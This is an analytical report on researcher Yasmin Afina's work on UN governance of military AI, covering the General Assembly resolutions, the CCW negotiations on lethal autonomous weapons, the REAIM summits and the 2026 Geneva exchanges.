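# Yasmin Afina on UN governance of military AI

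## Afina's role and the UN texts she comments on

Yasmin Afina is a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva who writes on how states should govern artificial intelligence in the military domain. The UN uses that phrase for all military applications of AI, from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting. The UN General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, adopted its first resolution on the subject in 2024 and has since adopted a second. The Secretary-General published a report between the two. These texts are the background to most of Afina's recent work.

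Yasmin Afina is a Researcher in UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, according to the institute's staff page, *Yasmin Afina*. She holds a PhD in international law from the University of Essex. Her thesis, *Combat Code Compliance* (2024), examines what international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in armed conflict, means for the development of AI targeting systems, before any commander uses them. She previously led work on AI policy at Chatham House, a London think tank, and gave evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS) lists her, in *GC REAIM Expert*, as an expert of the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an advisory body that the Dutch government launched in 2023.

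### UNIDIR and its funders

UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN. According to UNIDIR, the Secretary-General appoints its director after consulting its board, and the director reports to the General Assembly every year. Most of its funding comes from voluntary contributions, with a modest amount from the UN's regular budget. In 2025, according to UNIDIR's *Funding and support*, 44 donors gave $12 million. They included all five permanent members of the Security Council, two of which, the United States and Russia, voted against the General Assembly's resolution on military AI that December.

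A narrower group of donors is closely connected to Afina's own reports. Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft support her programme, and South Korea and Spain paid for the study behind her *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). All nine governments sponsored or co-sponsored the 2025 resolution, and three have hosted the summits that the study covers. Microsoft also supported the launch of UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics, which UNIDIR (2026) describes as a project to bring companies and researchers into the discussion alongside states.

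There is no evidence here that a funder shaped a conclusion. Each report carries a notice that the views are the author's sole responsibility and do not necessarily reflect those of the UN, UNIDIR or the sponsors. Still, some of the parties with an interest in the future of the summits or the place of industry helped pay for Afina's work on those subjects, and readers should consider this when weighing her recommendations.

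### Reading her work

Much of what Afina publishes under her own name reports what other people told her. Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) and the 2026 report each draw on five regional consultations, and she attended all ten. She presents the first as UNIDIR's reflections on what came out of the meetings, and the second as a summary of participants' views with some of UNIDIR's observations. A single page can therefore include the views of a government, UNIDIR and Afina herself.

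Afina's grammar usually shows whether she is reporting states' views or giving her own. When she writes in the 2024 report that states want to move beyond norms, principles and political commitments, she is reporting their views. She also writes there that differences between regions are not inherently harmful to an aligned international approach. She doesn't attribute that claim to any state, so it is fair to treat it as her own judgement. Some sentences are harder to classify. In 2026 she describes the need to concentrate on implementation as a central conclusion "emerging from the consultations", which makes it partly a finding about what participants said and partly a recommendation.

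Afina also often writes with Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads her programme and reviewed both consultation reports. For example, they wrote *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a policy note for a series that the British foreign ministry funded. The experts in that series chose their own topics, and the notes do not represent the views of the Global Commission as a whole. Nothing in the note separates her opinions from his, so its claims belong to both.

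The same two researchers wrote a briefing note to help governments prepare their submissions to the Secretary-General's report. UNIDIR says the note provides background, a set of considerations and a reading list. The institute then made its own submission. Afina therefore comments on the UN process partly as someone who has worked inside it.

### Three tracks

States discuss military AI in three main places, and Afina writes about all of them.

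The oldest discussion takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty, and concerns only lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). States have not agreed on a final definition, but a common description is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses this description. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the talks since 2017. The group works by consensus, and its latest mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding.

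The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) take place outside the UN. The Netherlands organised the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The summits cover military AI in general, and companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. Each ends with a non-binding outcome document that states may endorse. More than 50 states endorsed the first document, the Call to Action. The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced the Blueprint for Action. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4–5 February 2026, about five months later than planned.

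The General Assembly was the last to take up military AI. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security, considers draft resolutions before the full Assembly votes on them. No state has a veto in either body, and the resolutions do not bind governments. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2023 but did not address AI in the military domain as a subject until its 2024 session, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*.

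The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also drafted both of the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI, and a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch, has chaired the GGE.

### Resolution 79/239, December 2024

The two governments introduced their first draft in autumn 2024 with more than 60 co-sponsors. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The General Assembly adopted the text, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024), on 24 December as resolution 79/239.

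In the resolution's main legal statement, paragraph 1, the Assembly affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law, "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI. The preamble defines the life cycle as eleven stages, from pre-design through testing, sale and procurement to decommissioning. The resolution does not cover civilian AI.

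The words "matters governed by it" limit the affirmation a good deal. States agreed that existing law applies to design and procurement wherever it already did, but not on which rules bind an engineer who picks training data or an official who buys a targeting tool. That question is close to the subject of Afina's thesis.

The rest of the text is cautious. The preamble lists possible benefits, such as better protection of civilians, and risks including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, bias in data, and the spread of the technology to armed groups. It also mentions a need for safeguards, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. In the operative paragraphs, the Assembly encourages states to keep assessing the issue and to convene exchanges, and calls on them to give developing countries voluntary help.

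Only the Secretary-General received a firm task. Under paragraphs 7 and 8, he must seek states' views on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". He must also invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and report to the next session. The restriction kept the exercise separate from the GGE's work.

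### The Secretary-General's report, June 2025

On 12 February 2025, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked governments for their views on military AI, with a deadline of 11 April. António Guterres published the result on 5 June as document A/80/78, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2025). Bruun and colleagues count 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A similar request on lethal autonomous weapons systems in 2024 drew views from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. The 31 states include China and Russia but not the United States. Microsoft is the only company in the annex.

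As with Afina's reports, readers need to know whose views they are reading. Sections II to VI summarise what states wrote, and section VII gives Guterres's own conclusions. The summary uses phrases such as "several States" instead of naming countries, so readers have to check the annex to find out which government holds a view.

The states saw speed and scale as AI's main advantages. They mentioned its use in surveillance, logistics, maintenance, training and decision-support systems, which give commanders information or recommendations but leave the decision to them. Some thought more accurate information could reduce harm to civilians. The states' worries included less time for decisions, loss of human control, operators who trust the software too much, unintended escalation, opaque models and dependence on outside suppliers.

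On what should follow, the submissions conflict:

- Some states preferred a legally binding framework, and others saw no need at present for new legal measures.
- Several called for norms, rules and principles for the whole life cycle, while several others rejected the very concept of norms of responsible use because it did not enjoy consensus.
- Several wanted a dedicated UN process such as an open-ended working group, in which every member state may take part. An opposing view was that a new UN process would be inappropriate at this time.
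- Some considered the GGE the best forum for military AI in general, and others objected that its mandate is too specific and that not every state is a party to the treaty.

Guterres took firmer positions in his own section. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant", and he urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, will make any decision on using nuclear weapons. He considered the Assembly's affirmation on international law an important baseline, but said important questions about how the law applies remained unresolved. He noted that governments had so far discussed military AI largely outside the UN. In paragraph 66, he formally recommended that governments use the session that opened in September 2025 to start work towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

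### Resolution 80/58, December 2025

The Netherlands and South Korea submitted a second draft resolution that autumn, with 66 co-sponsors. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the First Committee approved it on 6 November over the opposition of the United States and Russia. The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December, according to UNODA's meeting page and Bruun and colleagues' citation of the resolution. A UNODA (2026) note to governments gives 5 December, possibly the day the document was issued; the printed text of 79/239 also carries a later date, a week after its adoption.

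In paragraphs 9 and 10, the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva, a single three-day meeting in 2026 where states would discuss the Secretary-General's report. International organisations, the Red Cross, academia, civil society and industry could participate fully. The Office for Disarmament Affairs would then write a factual summary for the First Committee. The meeting was set for 15–17 June 2026.

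Bruun and colleagues regard this as a step towards the process Guterres had asked for. It is a small step, because the Assembly gave the meeting no mandate to negotiate or make recommendations and scheduled no second meeting. Bruun and colleagues suggest that Geneva was chosen over New York for the expertise built up there during a decade of talks on autonomous weapons, and that diplomats based there may be better able to keep the two discussions from duplicating each other.

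The UN General Assembly's voting record for 79/239 and, for 80/58, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* give these results:

| | 79/239 (24 December 2024) | 80/58 (1 December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 159 | 167 |
| Against | 2: North Korea, Russia | 5: Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Abstaining | 5: Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia | 5: Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, Saudi Arabia |
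| Not voting | 27 | 16 |

Eight more states voted in favour in 2025 than in 2024, but eleven more states voted overall and the share of votes cast in favour fell from about 96 to 94 per cent, so the increase is weaker evidence of growing support than it appears. Burundi, Israel and the United States changed their votes from yes to no, and Argentina changed from yes to abstention. The American change matters most because the United States is one of the two leading AI powers and had voted for the resolution that began the process.

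Texts that pass with majorities this large also tend to require little of states. On the same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. This time France and the United Kingdom joined the United States and Russia in voting against.

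## Why she wants talks on more than autonomous weapons

For about ten years, governments at the UN discussed military AI almost entirely as a question about lethal autonomous weapons. Afina argues, mostly together with UNIDIR colleagues, that those talks leave out much of what armed forces do with AI, including software that influences whom soldiers attack. She doesn't oppose the talks themselves.

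### Two categories that only partly overlap

Afina and Persi Paoli wrote in their 2025 policy note that not all military AI is a LAWS and not every LAWS is necessarily military AI.

An air force that uses AI to predict when an engine will need repair is using military AI, but no weapon is involved. A decision-support system that analyses battlefield data and suggests high-value targets is closer to being a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). It is not one if a commander still decides on each attack, but an error in its output can still get civilians killed.

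They give no example of an autonomous weapon that works without machine learning, but Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from around 1990, is a reasonable one. It circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source. Nobody picks the particular radar beforehand, and comparing a signal with a stored list takes no machine learning.

The description of LAWS that the GGE agreed in September 2026 is consistent with this. Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The description resembles the common one but adds a reference to loss of life, and it does not contain the words "artificial intelligence". The group left out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず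 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

### Her remarks to the Security Council

On 4 April 2025, at an informal Arria-formula meeting of Security Council members, Afina welcomed General Assembly resolution 79/239 as a "pivotal moment". According to UNIDIR (2025), she was referring to multilateral discussion of military AI, because the Assembly had addressed uses beyond lethal autonomous weapons systems for the first time.

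South Korea helped organise the meeting and the Netherlands co-hosted it, so speakers had reason to praise the resolution the two countries had drafted. Afina went further than the resolution and asked for a yearly Security Council session on AI, independent platforms for global dialogue, more regional cooperation, and national AI strategies that governments review regularly.

In the same remarks, Afina also praised the Paris Declaration on human control in AI-enabled weapon systems, which 27 states had endorsed. But the six priorities she named, including data governance, trust and the human role throughout a system's life cycle, apply to AI used for logistics as much as to AI used in weapons.

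### The July 2025 road map

Three months later UNIDIR published a longer version of the case, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace and Security*, by Persi Paoli, Afina, Grand-Clement and colleagues (2025). Six researchers wrote it in their independent capacity, so its claims are not Afina's alone. They call LAWS "an important yet narrow field of application".

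Their argument rests partly on the range of military uses for AI: command, intelligence, autonomous vehicles, cyber operations, logistics, training and administration. Even the routine uses matter for security, in their view, because an army that can't move supplies or personnel can't mobilise, which gives an enemy reason to attack the software that manages them.

A stronger part of her argument concerns how AI fails. If most of the combatants in a surveillance system's training data are men, the system may misidentify a civilian man as a fighter. An intelligence system may classify carrying arms as a threat where local custom accepts it. A system that passed its tests in a desert may perform badly in snow, which becomes a problem when allies share models. All of these failures can occur without an autonomous weapon, because a human can approve an attack based on a system's error. Rules that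 apply only to weapons that attack without human approval would not cover these cases.

The six researchers also point out that, outside war, some armed forces patrol borders, help the police or deliver disaster relief. The GGE works from humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, so its text has little bearing on an AI system that an army uses to watch a border in peacetime.

Persi Paoli and colleagues take two points from the briefing note that Persi Paoli and Afina had written for governments. The first is that states understand the word "military" differently, though Persi Paoli and colleagues argue that this need not block agreement. The second is a possible benefit of AI, which could combine data on blast radius, population density and timing to advise a commander whether a strike would be lawful, or suggest a tactic that puts fewer civilians at risk. They name no armed force that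 has achieved this when they make the point.

Their recommendations come to ten steps, of which one is multilateral, two are regional and seven are national:

- At the UN, states would set up a process with regular meetings on military AI as a whole. They would first agree core principles and could later turn these into voluntary norms, perhaps as a code of conduct or a political declaration. The process could also produce confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to make states more open and predictable to one another, and a programme of capacity-building.
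- Regional organisations would adapt such measures to local conditions and compare notes with other regions.
- Each government would write a national strategy, create bodies to review AI projects, govern its data, manage systems over their whole life cycle, train its personnel and revise its military guidelines, including rules of engagement. It would also adopt measures for transparency and accountability.

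None of the ten steps is a ban, so a government could take all of them and still field a weapon that selects human targets by itself, provided its own lawyers and ethics board approved. The road map therefore complements a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons but is a poor substitute for one.

### The expert group in Geneva

In May 2025, Afina and Persi Paoli gave a mixed assessment of the GGE. They liked its openness. Unless states object, researchers and civil society can speak in the meetings, often in time set aside for them, and can organise side events. Some delegations bring technical experts. Interpretation into the six official UN languages is generally available.

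Afina and Persi Paoli are concerned that travel to Geneva is expensive and that delegates from the Global South may also need visas. Some countries send only a diplomat already posted in the city, who may be handling several other subjects. They also think the consensus rule and limited time can keep discussion too general to get into technical detail, although they accept that consensus makes every state's voice count.

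The GGE's last session under its old mandate, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, bore out some of this. On the final day, American and Russian diplomats cut several safeguards from the draft, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) summarised in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. They removed a requirement that systems work predictably and reliably, a request that states consider ethics, and a call for humans to review AI-selected targets before a strike. They did so in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

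So the worry about small delegations was justified, and the openness that Afina and Persi Paoli praised disappeared when it mattered most. Their point about technical depth is less well supported. The group had met for 30 days over three years, and its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting in September that the draft had moved delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technological questions, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States had evidently discussed predictability and reliability in some detail, but the consensus rule allowed a few of them to remove the results at the end.

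A good deal survived in the text. Under the version summarised in 日本時事新聞, states should operate LAWS under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to switch a system off where feasible. They should also take measures against biased data and operators' tendency to trust machines too much, two of the problems in the UNIDIR road map, and they cannot pass responsibility to a machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross objected that the group had mostly restated general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

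### The case for putting weapons first

Campaigners for a treaty thought even the weakened text was enough to start from. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called on states to adopt a negotiating mandate in November. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By August 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the CCW.

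These groups were pressing for a treaty and not arguing against wider talks, but a diplomat who covers several subjects has to choose which meetings to prepare for. Afina and Persi Paoli themselves describe delegations in that position. The LAWS talks have an agreed text and a large group of states ready to use it, while the wider talks have neither. The harm from autonomous weapons is also more immediate. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts.

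Little in the record suggests that the wider talks have drawn support away from a treaty. More states became willing to negotiate on LAWS in the same months that the Assembly took up military AI in general. 日本時事新聞 reported that on 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution calling on CCW parties to move to negotiations on LAWS. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The draft followed earlier Assembly resolutions on LAWS, including 78/241 in 2023 and 79/62 in 2024.

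### Where a weapon system ends

A different objection is that two sets of talks need a boundary. Resolution 79/239 presupposes one, but nobody has drawn it clearly.

Sari's analysis of the GGE text for EJIL: Talk! shows how hard it is to decide which systems count as LAWS. The GGE's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, which tied a component to the weapon's own operation. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would fall outside that wording, because the battery can fire without the data. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In den Bosch told delegates that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third unit may fire. These roles can change during an operation, so it may be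 impossible to know in advance which combination is a LAWS.

The same image-analysis software could then count as decision support in one operation, where an officer approves each target, and as part of a LAWS in another. A government that disliked the rules in one forum could say its system belonged in the other. Russia has already told the CCW that discussing LAWS anywhere else would be counterproductive. Because the same software could fall into either category, Russia could raise that objection to almost any wider discussion of targeting.

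But the unclear boundary also supports Afina's argument. If the same software may or may not count as LAWS depending on how an army uses it, rules on its data, testing and documentation have to apply before anyone knows whether it will. The GGE covers that stage only for LAWS.

One could also argue for narrower rules that cover only weapons that depend on machine learning. The GGE's description treats a Harpy and a drone guided by a neural network alike, although the drone can behave unpredictably in situations missing from its training data. A narrower rule would address that danger directly, but it would give states a reason to argue about what counts as AI, and it would not cover older autonomous weapons. The Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons avoids both problems because it depends on how a weapon behaves rather than how it is built.

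### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened in Geneva on 16 November. It gave member states a chance to start negotiations based on the GGE's text. The CCW works through protocols, separate agreements on particular kinds of weapon that bind only the states that join them. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol banning blinding lasers, which no army had yet used.

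Governments had very different plans. The United States wanted a non-binding document, which states could revise easily and apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that careful use of autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. The table is based on the account in 日本時事新聞.

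| | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft to the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft to the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

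Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Their support was not enough, because any one party can block a decision. Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, describes how the text changed on the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, the draft still required the GGE to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly refused both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

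Under the mandate states adopted, the GGE will develop an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature. It will consider how existing humanitarian law applies to LAWS, which measures would help states implement that law, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. Its report must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. The group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. 日本時事新聞 dates the decision to 20 November, the last scheduled day, while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reports that the talks ended on Saturday the 21st.

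The new mandate is a modest advance because it asks for an instrument rather than elements of one, as the previous mandate did. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but granted that one could see the glass as half empty. Austria had warned in September that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve nothing. Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now look outside the CCW. Procedure alone can use up a CCW meeting. The conference never adopted its agenda, and the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

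This record supports Afina in one respect. If governments had left all of military AI to the CCW, as some preferred, progress on decision support, logistics and intelligence would now depend on the same consensus. But the record gives her much less reason to expect stronger rules from the wider talks. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea opposed both the 2025 resolution on military AI and the 2026 draft on LAWS, and the voluntary norms in the road map would apply to their armed forces only if those governments chose to follow them.

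## Should states decide inside the UN or at the REAIM summits?

Afina wants governments to discuss military AI as a whole, and since 2024 they have been able to do so at both the UN General Assembly and the REAIM summits. Her 2026 report ends with a division of labour in which states would hold their talks with one another at the UN and use the summits to work out with companies and researchers how to put principles into practice. Much of this comes from the governments she listened to rather than from Afina. Neither venue has the full cooperation of the United States, China and Russia.

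### Three summits, three documents

The organisers of the 2023 summit in The Hague mainly wanted to move military AI up political agendas. At the Seoul summit, South Korea used the Blueprint for Action to set out principles, including compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunction.

Pathways to Action, the A Coruña document (REAIM, 2026), is mostly about practice. The voluntary measures it proposes to governments include keeping audit trails, testing systems for defined uses, reviewing new weapons for legality and appointing a national official for responsible AI. They also include sharing information about their policies, visiting one another's facilities and considering crisis-communication arrangements.

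| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

The figures for the first two summits come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Harjani and Liu of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore. They count 85 states at A Coruña, 40 of which had endorsed the declaration three weeks later. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 endorsers. At least 28 are European, four are African and three are Latin American.

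Harjani and Liu blame the summit's delay and the worsening relations between the United States, China and Europe. They think blaming the new UN discussions is misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. But that shows only that these two countries meant the tracks to complement each other. Other governments may have used the UN track as a reason to put less effort into the summits, and some told Afina they intended to.

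### Ten consultations

Afina's evidence about the summits comes from the two rounds of regional consultations. The Netherlands and South Korea organised both with local partners, and Spain joined them for the second.

The first round took place between February and June 2024 in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. Experts from the UN, military universities and research institutes attended alongside government representatives. The organisers asked about each region's main challenges, obstacles to cooperation, humanitarian law, good practice, priorities for international talks and next steps.

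The second round ran from May to December 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. This time the organisers also asked governments why they had or had not endorsed the summit documents, and how REAIM should fit with the discussions starting at the UN.

Opinion on the venue seems to have shifted since 2024, when Afina reported that some states valued talks outside the UN for their flexibility and inclusivity, while others insisted on staying inside it. In the 2026 report, Afina writes that "a significant number of states across regions" doubted whether a forum outside the UN could last as a place for talks between governments. States with little money and few staff said they would prioritize the UN's First Committee.

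The General Assembly had adopted resolution 79/239 in the meantime, which probably explains part of the shift. The organisers' new question may also have contributed. In 2025 they asked how REAIM should interact with other efforts given "the need for effective complementarity", and that wording favours answers that give each venue a role.

Another reason for caution is that the summits' hosts convened the meetings, and some participants wanted to know how they had chosen whom to invite. Afina also usually attributes views to "some participants" or "a number of states", so a reader can't tell how many governments held them.

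### What governments liked and disliked

States that supported REAIM liked being able to talk informally and particularly valued hearing from companies about what the technology can do. Some participants also welcomed the presence of both foreign and defence ministries, although others felt the defence sector had been left out.

Several governments said the summit documents had helped them write national policies or carry out legal reviews of new weapons. African participants pointed out that many of the continent's strategies dated from 2024 and 2025, and credited the first round of consultations with raising awareness. That may be right, but the African Union's continental AI strategy could also explain the timing. Afina had reported in 2024 that many African governments were waiting for it before finishing their own.

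The complaints were more varied:

- **Procedure.** The UN has known rules for negotiating a text, and participants wanted similar clarity from REAIM. They also didn't know whom to contact between summits.
- **Image.** A number of participants saw the initiative as Western-led and worried about double standards.
- **Drafts.** Some governments had commented on the Blueprint online before the Seoul summit, but a few first saw the text when they arrived. Endorsement can require approval from several ministries, so this was too late for them.
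- **Content.** Some states wanted more on the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. Others wanted the documents to specify which forms of human involvement are acceptable. Latin American and Caribbean states wanted more emphasis on preventing risks, and several objected to the Blueprint's reference to nuclear weapons, which they feared could legitimise them.

The A Coruña text is better on content than on procedure. It acknowledges "existing asymmetries" between countries and doesn't mention nuclear weapons. But it contains no rules on invitations or drafting, no permanent point of contact for REAIM and no long-term strategy.

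Harjani and Liu attribute the omission of nuclear weapons to nuclear-armed states, which would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. The hosts may also have been responding to the Latin American objection, which was fresh because they had held that region's consultation only two months before the summit. If they dropped the subject to win support there, they gained little, since only Chile, Ecuador and Panama are listed as endorsers. The omission also disappointed participants from other regions, who had thought the subject promising for informal talks.

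### Declining to sign

Afina observes that many states that did not endorse the Blueprint kept attending the consultations, so declining to endorse a document did not necessarily mean refusing to engage. Some of these states were still writing a national AI strategy and did not want to endorse an international text before they had a position of their own.

Her evidence is selective, because governments with no interest in REAIM were unlikely to come to a REAIM consultation to say so. The UN votes give better support. Since 167 states voted for resolution 80/58 and 45 endorsed Pathways to Action, at least 122 backed the resolution without endorsing the summit text. They can't all oppose discussing military AI. But voting for a resolution that creates a three-day meeting commits a state to little, and it doesn't show that these states would accept the principles in the summit documents.

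### What "responsible" means

A deeper disagreement concerns the word "responsible" in REAIM's name. Some states said in the consultations that international discussions, especially at the UN, should not encourage lethal force and should concentrate on preventing AI from making armed forces more lethal. Others thought that, given how wars are now fought, adopting military AI within the law was itself responsible.

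Afina doesn't choose between them, writing that there is no universally acknowledged answer. She reports that states on both sides wanted REAIM to set out a long-term strategy so they could judge whether it suited them. But a clear strategy could drive some of them away. A government that wants fewer lethal systems and one that wants better ones can both endorse "responsible" AI as long as nobody defines the term. Pathways to Action is closer to the position of the government that wants better systems, because it opens with the benefits of military AI and doesn't call for any state to give up a capability.

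This split also weakens Afina's own claim, in the conclusion to the 2026 report, that the question is no longer which principles underpin responsible military AI but how to put them into practice. States agree on general principles such as legal compliance, but an official deciding whether to buy a targeting system needs to know whether the aim is restraint or adoption.

### Who would do what

According to the 2026 report, many states preferred to hold talks between governments at the UN and did not want REAIM to duplicate or compete with it. A number of participants saw REAIM's long-term value as an "implementation accelerator and multi-stakeholder bridge" that would leave space for the UN's First Committee.

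These are participants' views, and Afina reports growing differences over whether to keep REAIM as a forum for such talks at all. Her own position is more general. In the 2024 report she argued that international, regional and national processes should complement one another rather than compete, and she accepted regional differences only if international coordination was effective. She also asked for more than one forum in her 2025 remarks to the Security Council. She seems to favour keeping several venues, but the exact split between the UN and REAIM comes from the participants she was summarising.

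UNIDIR also works both inside the UN and at the REAIM summits. It facilitated the 2025 consultations, and it led sessions at A Coruña on putting principles into practice (UNIDIR 2026).

The split lets companies explain testing methods at a summit without slowing down a negotiation. But the principles REAIM would help implement come from its own documents, which most UN members have not endorsed. Some participants already worried that talks outside the UN would influence their national positions and international commitments. If the General Assembly later agreed on different principles, governments would have to revise whatever they had built on the summit texts.

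According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Responsible by Design*, REAIM's own advisers, the Global Commission, also recommended a permanent and inclusive multilateral dialogue, echoing Guterres. Harjani and Liu note that Pathways to Action does not include this recommendation.

### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

The informal exchanges gave governments a chance to discuss the venue directly. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists 13 sessions over three days. The first day began with general statements and terminology, including what "responsibility" means for military AI. Three sessions followed AI's life cycle from design to decommissioning. Others covered its combination with other technologies, capacity-building and existing initiatives, and the last afternoon was for next steps.

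The agenda lists Afina as a speaker in Session 3, on current developments and trends, with Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy and Arif Furkan Mendi of the defence company HAVELSAN. Her programme head, Persi Paoli, was the only speaker listed for the session on normative proposals.

Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that many participants in the discussions, which the United States did not attend, warned of faster decisions, less time for human judgement and more civilian casualties. Speakers discussed software already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which had helped American forces identify targets in Iran earlier that year.

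The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure, and participants reached no consensus on what to do. According to Klare, they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful.

Vestner and Cleobury go further in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). They write that most states wanted a new, universal UN process, and that many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice. The two accounts are compatible, but agreeing to talk again commits a government to much less than creating a working group does.

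Kenya announced at the Geneva meeting that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. This settled the doubt Harjani and Liu had raised in February about whether there would be another summit. An African host may also help address the complaint that REAIM is Western-led.

### Washington, Moscow and Beijing

Klare reported that the American delegation explained its vote against resolution 80/58 by warning of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That is hard to defend as a description of the resolution, since the Assembly had only arranged a meeting without power to negotiate. The warning is more reasonable as a prediction, because Guterres had asked for a dedicated process and some participants in June proposed a binding ban. Even so, neither a resolution nor a treaty could bind the United States against its will.

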